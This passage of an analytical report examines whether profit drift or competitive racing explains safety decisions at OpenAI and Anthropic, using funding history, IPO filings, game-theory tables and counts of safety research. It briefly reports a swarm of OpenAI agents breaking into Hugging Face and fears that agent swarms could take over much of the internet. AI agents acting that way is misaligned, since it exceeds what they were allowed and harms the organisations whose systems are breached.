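
### What frontier AI costs

The capital argument rests on the size of those sums. It holds that frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, costs more than a nonprofit can raise. OpenAI (2024) made this argument in a December post about why its structure had to change. The organization began in 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It raised $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts worth at least $100 million. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash donations.

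OpenAI then set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, which raised over $100 million that year and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2020, OpenAI had to show that its technology could earn money before it reached AGI in order to raise more, so it built its first product. At the end of 2024, it noted that large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

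The cap was already generous, allowing some investors to earn up to 100 times what they had put in. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that this would have meant $1.3 trillion for Microsoft's $13 billion. Yet Fortune (2024) reported that the cap and the unusual structure may have put some investors off, and that OpenAI wanted more money even after raising $6.6 billion in what was then the largest venture capital round in history. OpenAI later wrote that its services needed hundreds of billions of dollars and "may eventually require trillions". Since its restructuring in October 2025, all stockholders share proportionally in any rise in the company's value, which OpenAI says helps it raise capital and keep talented staff.

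This sequence is the clearest illustration of drift at an AI company. Donations were too small, so OpenAI took on investors. The investors wanted revenue, so OpenAI needed products. It later removed the limit on investors' returns to attract more investors. No step required anyone to reject the mission, and OpenAI maintains that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". But OpenAI wrote this history to justify a restructuring, so it had reason to present each step as unavoidable.

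Coverage of the 2026 trial added evidence from before OpenAI had a restructuring to defend. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an email Musk sent to his co-founders in 2018. He told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and added, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Sutskever testified that the founders began discussing a for-profit company after their system beat a top player of the video game Dota 2 in 2017, because they had realised that progress would take "a big computer". Altman said that immediately after that victory, Musk had called for far more capital.

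Musk and Altman disagreed about nearly everything else at the trial, so their agreement on the cost is good evidence that the founders believed it at the time, but weaker evidence that money was the only reason for the change. According to the report, the extent to which profit was the main motive remains in dispute. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told the Associated Press that people can build big things with nonprofit money alone, but that uncertainty about AI made OpenAI a risky investment in its early years.

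The capital argument also assumes that OpenAI had to build frontier AI itself. Musk's email was about competing with Google, and a research group that did not need to keep up with Google would have needed much less money. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, disputes this assumption: "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." In principle, the charity could help make AGI benefit everyone by testing other companies' models or working on rules for them. Oliver Hart, co-author of the theory of amoral drift, signed the letter, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. He evidently thought that regulators could still stop the drift in this case.

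OpenAI can reply that a charity without frontier models would have little influence over how AGI turns out. Whether that is right depends largely on what OpenAI's competitors would do, which is outside the scope of the drift account.

### Anthropic as a test

Almost any commercial decision by an AI company can look like confirmation of the drift account, so it matters whether any evidence could count against it. Hart and Zingales predicted that publicly traded companies would neglect social harm much more than privately held ones. OpenAI was privately held and controlled by a nonprofit, and the Harvard Law Review chapter changed the theory to fit what had happened there. OpenAI therefore cannot serve as independent evidence for the resulting superstakeholder version.

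Anthropic is a better test because its founders left OpenAI partly out of distrust of its leaders and set up a different structure. If drift happens regardless of who is in charge, Anthropic should move in the same direction.

Anthropic has taken on similar financial obligations, which it disclosed in a filing made public in October 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX.AI on terms running into 2029. The SpaceX.AI payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing power is available. Six months at that rate would cost $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

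The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company is not short of cash, since by the same account it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Most of its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. But a company that has committed so much to computing power has to keep growing, and each delayed release makes that harder.

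The filing also describes strong defences against investors. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists several classes of stock. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Strategic partners mostly hold shares that carry votes only where the law requires it, and employees other than the founders vote on only a few issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors.

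Hart and Zingales list founder control through special shares among the ways to keep a company clean. Such control makes a hostile bid nearly impossible, but it also rules out the remedy they prefer, a shareholder vote on the company's policy. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice" and must trust the founders to do right by humanity.

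If the superstakeholder theory is correct, these defences will not be enough, because suppliers can press Anthropic by threatening to withhold computing power, and staff by threatening to leave, whether or not they have votes. The theory would be much less plausible if Anthropic spent years accepting large losses for the sake of safety, and its staff and suppliers either supported this or failed to stop it. A steady retreat from costly commitments would support the theory if the founders kept control and still said they believed in those commitments.

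Companies in other industries give some reason to doubt that drift is inevitable. Charitable foundations control a number of large European companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, which Hart and Zingales mention. Studies cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* find that such companies do fairly well financially, and scholars think the structure can help preserve a foundation's mission. Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay, in *Strengthening Boards to Navigate the Intersection of Profit and Purpose*, also argue that companies can combine profit and purpose if they have effective boards. Fried and Reiter, according to Governance Intelligence, even warn of the reverse of drift, in which directors sacrifice investors' returns to the mission. However, AI companies differ from a brewer like Carlsberg because they have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders.

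### When a company gives up revenue

AI companies do sometimes turn down money, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Defenders of the drift account can say that such decisions protect long-term profit, since an accident or a scandal could cost more than a delay. This is often plausible, but if selling a model and withholding it both count as pursuing profit, no decision could refute the account. To make it testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which sacrifices a profit-seeking company would make. They might predict, for example, that it will delay a model after a public accident but not after a private warning.

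A more modest defence is that companies tend to drift from their missions, but not always. Leaders who believe in a mission can resist for a while, particularly when they have plenty of cash. On this view, a company can still make individual sacrifices, but they should become smaller or rarer as it takes on more investors and larger bills. A few delays in a single year are too little evidence to confirm or refute that prediction. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and making clear that it will not slow down alone. This fits the prediction, although a company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to sound like a normal business.

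Employees' behaviour is harder to explain with the superstakeholder version, which predicts that people with valuable shares will favour riskier and more profitable choices. Yet Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity so that he could stay free to criticise the company, and employees across the industry, many of whom presumably own shares in their companies, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

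Hart and Zingales's distinction between selling and voting may explain the letter. Signing it is like voting, because it lets people express a preference about the whole industry without giving up much. Quitting before their shares vest would cost them a lot of money and probably wouldn't stop any training run. An employee could therefore sincerely want the industry to slow down and still keep building the next model.

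## Does competition between companies explain more than conflict inside them?

A whole company can be in the same position as that employee. Suppose the directors, managers and staff of an AI company all want three more months of safety tests, but expect a rival to release a similar model next week. They may release their own model without the tests, because they would lose customers by waiting and the public would get a similar model next week either way. On this race account, a company can neglect safety even if it has no commercial camp, dishonest chief executive or impatient investors. Reforming one company would then achieve little unless its rivals slowed down too.

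### When each company would wait

Whether companies can get out of a race depends on what each would do if it knew the other was waiting. In the invented examples below, companies A and B each choose to wait for more tests or release now, without knowing the other's choice. The scores, with A's listed first, rank the outcomes from each company's own point of view, counting both profit and safety.

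Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A scores 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A scores 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Whatever B does, A scores one point more by releasing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had waited.

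Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement, such as a penalty for releasing. If a regulator took two points from any company that released, A would score only 2 by releasing alone and 0 if both released, so waiting would be better whatever B did. Better information alone would not help. If an inspector proved to A that B was waiting, A would release and take the 4.

Companies can sometimes enforce a bargain to wait themselves if they face the same choice repeatedly. A company that stops waiting gains one point now but loses one in every later round if its rival stops too. With these scores, the threat of that loss can keep both companies waiting if there is always at least an even chance of another round. The threat fails if a company thinks its next model could put it ahead for good.

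A small change in the scores produces what game theorists call an assurance game:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to wait if B waits, and releases only because it fears being left behind. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting earns A an average of 1 + 3*p* and releasing earns 2 + *p*, so waiting is better when *p* is above one-half. Neither company has to be punished for releasing, but each needs good evidence that the other is waiting, so the remedy is verification.

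Two companies that rush to release their models could be playing either game. Their executives' statements don't show which one, because in both games each company does better if both wait than if both release. An executive who would break an agreement to slow down therefore has as much reason to call for one as an executive who would keep it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The original September 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it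 lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic's example was protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND calls "currently not possible".

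Competition explains only part of this. Without rivals, a company's biology tests would be just as ambiguous and a hostile state's hackers just as hard to keep out, but the company could keep its old rule and pause until it had solved these problems. Competition helps explain why Anthropic rewrote the rule instead. The drift account also explains the rewrite, because Anthropic would have lost revenue and investors during a long pause even if no rival had overtaken it.

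Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by early July, and the policy still had an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

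Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones, though he admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself permanently. On his reading, the pledge was a move in an assurance game, in which Anthropic would wait if others did. But Anthropic wrote in its announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within months of its own, and it did not name a commitment that either had failed to match.

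### What insiders report

Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal account from September 2026, gives a small example of rivalry changing what a company works on. OpenAI's researchers tried to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics, after seeing unconfirmed rumours online that Anthropic had already solved it. They celebrated when they believed an internal model had succeeded. Nothing in the story suggests that OpenAI skipped a safety test to work on the problem.

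The same account shows how hard it is to separate the race to build better models from the competition for investors. In June, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Three days later it announced that it was on a path toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and its officials wrote that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week after that, OpenAI announced that it was aiming to build an automated AI researcher, said that a global body should be able to slow development if necessary, and disclosed its own filing on the same day. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, described the companies' leaders as well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom".

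Many employees agree with him about the trap. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories wanted the ability to slow the research but did not call for a pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so some of the people describing the pressure also decide how to respond to it.

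Comments on a letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI suggest that AI company staff disagree about which game their companies are in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that companies and countries by default have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off otherwise. This describes a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. His view makes most sense in an assurance game, where companies that learn others are willing to wait can act on it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred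 a plan to a panicked response.

The statement is good evidence that staff at several competing companies feel the same pressure. It is weaker evidence that the pressure leaves executives no choice, since staff may find it more comfortable to blame competition than their own employer. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, but neither promised to slow down by itself.

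### Amodei's plan and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about that race. Days later, on 12 September, the company's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei cited how quickly AI was helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

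Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from extra time. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the tables, he thinks the score for waiting has gone up, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

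His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that Anthropic committed only to being monitored, while any actual slowdown depended on others. This is accurate, but how much it matters depends on the incentives companies face. Letting evaluators in changes nobody's incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do. It is more useful in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it expected the others to, because it gives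 rivals the information they most need.

Outsiders can see a product release but not a training run. When Anthropic postponed a training run that autumn, *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. A rival could not have told from public information whether Anthropic was waiting, so an agreement to slow training needs inspectors much more than an agreement to delay a product does.

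Altman replied the same day that he agreed, and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If he is right about research, the companies would keep competing to develop abilities the public can't see. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

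The companies would also struggle to enforce a bargain among themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow progress as a pact between competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids. Within a week of the essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on those grounds. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but according to the race account, competition prevents companies from doing that.

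Amodei wanted the government to make talks between the companies possible. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes him as calling regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He therefore proposed verification for companies that would wait if others did, and enforcement for the rest.

### Raising standards by competing

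To explain its own part in the race, Anthropic also claims that a careful competitor can make the others more careful. Lawfare quotes the company calling its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that safety researchers also needed the most advanced models for their experiments.

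Amodei calls the intended effect a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it is supposed to work. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the other companies why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect.

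To show that this works, Anthropic would need a case in which a rival adopted a practice because Anthropic had, and kept it once it began to cost the rival money. Internal emails about lost recruits would be good evidence of the rival's motive. Amodei's story about recruits shows none of this, since he names no company or practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

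OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed. The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but companies building similar products could have arrived at similar rules because they faced the same public worries after ChatGPT. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is a clearer case because he was responding directly to Amodei. It is too early to know how much the promise will achieve, and thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they announced.

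Even if standards rise, Anthropic may have made the world less safe by speeding up the whole field. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In thezvi's view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, so it draws its rivals into both races. For anyone who thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, the higher standards don't justify the acceleration. A minor example of that acceleration is the rumour that led OpenAI's researchers to pursue a mathematics prize. Rivals can also copy Anthropic when it lowers its standards, and its claim to be leading a race to the top would look much weaker if other companies cited its dropped pledge when they loosened their own rules.

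### Who made the race?

Companies can use competition as an excuse. It may explain why a company hurries once it is competing, but Anthropic's founders chose to start another company at the frontier. Companies under the same pressure also behave differently from one another. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in autumn 2026 although no rival had agreed to wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Competition over release dates also does not explain why OpenAI's exit papers threatened the equity of people who criticised it.

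The scores in the tables also depend on who runs each company. A board that worries mostly about catastrophe may rank both companies waiting above releasing alone, so it faces an assurance game. If sales managers or investors gain influence over that board, releasing alone may become its preferred outcome, and the company then faces a prisoner's dilemma even though its rival has not changed. Competition can therefore explain why all the companies are under pressure to hurry, while conflict inside one of them may decide whether it would stop if the others did.

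Companies also help create the race they cite, especially the race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through a decade of lobbying. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill on safety testing, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

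Anthropic has contributed as well. It argues in an essay about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei has long called for limits on China's access to advanced chips. He may well believe this, but even a sincere warning about a rival can speed up a race. The lobbying record concerns China, however, so it does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are not really competing for customers, staff and investors.

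### Would slowing down help China?

The Trump administration's main argument against a slowdown is that the United States must stay ahead of China. According to the Wall Street Journal account, officials fear that China could become the world's main supplier and gain diplomatic and military strength if it had the more powerful AI. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The administration's argument in effect adds a third player to the tables. If OpenAI and Anthropic both wait and a Chinese company does not, they may give up their lead for nothing.

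Amodei accepts much of this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would support a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He would protect their lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and by guarding models against theft. The size of that lead limits how long a slowdown he could support. If China were six months behind and kept its pace, a three-month American delay would meet his condition, but the extra year or two he hopes for would not, unless the restrictions slowed China by about as much. He and thezvi both think the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions.

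China's goal in the race also matters. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The heads of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but they have spent far less on it than American companies have. If Beijing mainly wants its factories and offices to use AI, a pause in training the most advanced American models would harm the United States less than the administration fears, because American companies could keep selling their existing models.

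The measures that would make a slowdown safe for America also make it harder to persuade China to join. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay that criticises Amodei, says he overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and provoke the response the first country feared. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use it to warn each other after an accident, but not to check whether each other's companies were slowing down.

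## Which safety work costs a company money, and which earns it?

Slowing down costs an AI company sales, but much of the other work these companies call safety does not. For example, training a chatbot not to insult its users also makes it easier to sell, so an executive who cared only about revenue would still pay for it.

Safety research can benefit a company in three ways, according to Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. It can improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Set against the likely costs, these benefits differ a good deal from one kind of work to another:

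| Kind of work | What the company can gain | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions | A more helpful product | Little, unless the method takes years to work |
| Blocking misuse | Fewer scandals and more trust from business customers | Some legitimate requests, and sometimes peak performance |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Evidence for regulators and customers | Reputation or time, if the result is bad |
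| Holding back a release | Protection from a costly accident | Sales, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Studying harm among users | Early notice of faults | Lawsuits, and usage if the remedy is to use the product less |

### Safety work that improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made models much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable.

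People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, according to a finding cited in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). Companies also have more reason to improve methods that work now than to develop ones that might be needed later, such as debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Debate might help people supervise models that know more than they do, but it still needs years of research.

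Blocking misuse helps sales too, up to a point. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, and a hospital or carmaker will not buy a system that behaves unpredictably. But a safeguard that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes developers as trying to minimise harm without refusing too much.

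Some safeguards may cost a company very little. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Its score on questions about those subjects fell almost to the level of guessing, while its general performance hardly changed.

### Tests, delays and unwelcome findings

How much a safety test helps a company depends partly on the result, since a good result reassures customers and regulators. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for some general-purpose models. Preparing a model for a test, such as by teaching it to use the internet, can also show developers how to make it more capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, includes some risk evaluations in the work that competing developers might share out of self-interest.

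A bad test result can damage a company's reputation or delay a launch, so the company has a reason to prefer easy tests. Delaney and colleagues point out that hiring outside testers only partly solves this, because companies may give the work to whoever sets easier tests.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with varied outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. A company that wanted the benefits of testing without its largest potential cost would test more and promise less about what it will do if a test goes badly. This pattern could also have other causes, such as Anthropic's discovery that its tests could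 not show clearly whether a model was dangerous.

Whether a company profits from delaying a release depends on how much of the damage from an accident it would bear. In an invented example, a three-month delay would cost a company $3 billion in profit and cut the chance of a serious accident from 6% to 2%. The accident would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $100 billion. On average, the delay would save the company $2 billion in accident costs, which is less than the $3 billion in lost profit, so the company releases the model without waiting. But the delay would also save everyone else $4 billion on average, so the company and everyone else would together be $3 billion better off if it waited. The company would choose to wait only if its own share of the damage exceeded $75 billion.

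Studying how AI models harm users need not cost much, but it can produce evidence for people who sue. Companies hold detailed records of how people use their models, and these could reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy about such records "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". Lawsuits can also motivate companies to study harm. The chatbot company Character.ai faces claims that its addictive design encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and a company in that position has reason to find similar cases before they lead to more lawsuits.

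Fixing a safety problem may cost a company more than researching it. Chalkidis and Søgaard want chatbots to encourage users who become too dependent to stop using them, but see no apparent economic incentive for companies to build this. Advertising, which Zoë Hitzig objected to when she left OpenAI, would worsen this conflict between safety and revenue.

### What company researchers publish

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted only technical research on large-scale accidents or misuse, which left 80 papers. They assigned each paper to one of 11 categories and considered what a company would gain from the work.

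| Research area | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) | 19 | Attracts recruits and may help improve models |
| Robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens markets where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help satisfy regulators |
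| Preventing models from seeking power | 3 | Weak, because remedies may limit what models can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design (new methods with stronger guarantees) | 2 | Weak, because products would not improve soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps prevent scandals and comply with privacy law |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Weak, because the work may cause alarm or create liability |
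| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed: useful for products, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Weak, apart from allowing wider use of such models |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have a commercial reason to work on all of them. But incentives explain the interpretability work less easily, because few customers notice it. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than incentives do. Incentives also don't easily explain why there were only three papers on honesty, which would be very valuable commercially. The review deliberately excluded companies' values, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from incentives.

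It also counted only published papers. Companies may keep research on robustness secret so that attackers can't learn from it, and the search didn't cover relevant work Google DeepMind had done on interacting systems. Still, the empty category turned out to be important when, two years later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily, while Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Its author suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen because its product teams publish more, while the company does as much safety research as before.

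Strauss and colleagues also looked at what happens after a product reaches the public. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keywords and an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories:

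- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- AI agents
- interpretability
- policy
- privacy and security

Companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Only 4% of company papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527, after adjusting for shared authorship) dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. For universities, the figure was also only 6%. The 1,527 papers cover generative AI research of every kind, so the companies' figure would be considerably higher as a share of their safety research.

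The separate counts give mixed support to the incentive explanation. Errors and invented facts drive customers away, and 1.6% of company papers dealt with accuracy, compared with 0.8% of university papers. Companies paid less attention than universities to misinformation (0.5% against 1.5%) and medicine (0.6% against 1.5%). But papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour made up about 0.4% in both groups, and no paper in either group dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so fear of losing sales cannot fully explain why these topics received so little attention. The search relied on words such as "sycophancy" and "addictive" in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a study of emotional dependence that used other terms.

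Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar gap more recently. They searched conference papers and the technical documents of seven developers from 2022 to 2025. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. They found none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work.

They offer several reasons besides profit for this neglect, though they admit the list rests heavily on their own perception. Dependence is harder to test for than slurs, because it develops over many conversations while a slur can be spotted in a single reply. Academics may also follow the companies' interests because the companies have the money, computing power and talent. Both reasons would help explain why universities neglect the same subjects as the companies.

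A company can therefore spend much more on safety while mostly doing work its product needs anyway. A promise to devote a given share of its research to safety means little unless the company also specifies what that work will be.

### People whom current systems harm

Strauss and colleagues blame ideas as well as incentives. They argue that concern about human extinction led researchers to study models and neglect the products people use. The present-harms critique extends this argument. The two camps that Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described at OpenAI disagreed about how to build AGI, but both were preoccupied with a technology that did not yet exist. Their dispute had little to do with workers in the AI industry or people whom existing systems had misjudged.

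*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro, argues that the usual definition of AI safety leaves harms from racism against Black people to the separate field of AI ethics. In Silva's view, using that definition means deciding "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". The cases left to AI ethics include face-analysis systems that have made more errors for some groups than for others, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models that have shown prejudice against Black speakers' dialect.

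Silva draws on Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru and her co-author Torres argued in 2024 that much of the AI safety movement's thinking descends from eugenics, and compared it to a religion that promises paradise and threatens apocalypse. On this view, fear of a dangerous superintelligence makes believers want to build one first. The movement's intellectual origins can't show whether the danger is real, but they may help explain which dangers the field overlooks.

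When an interviewer asked Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't mean every present harm should wait, because how much effort each danger deserves also depends on how likely it is and how much the effort would achieve.

Silva measured the division by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

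The method accounts for part of this result. Each paper could belong to only one field, and Silva's definition of ethics included discrimination, but the definition of safety did not. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have counted as ethics even if its authors called it safety research. The growth of safety research is a more reliable finding, but it describes the whole field rather than the companies.

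Silva's evidence on safety frameworks is more relevant to companies. Most frameworks set thresholds for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. NVIDIA's requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

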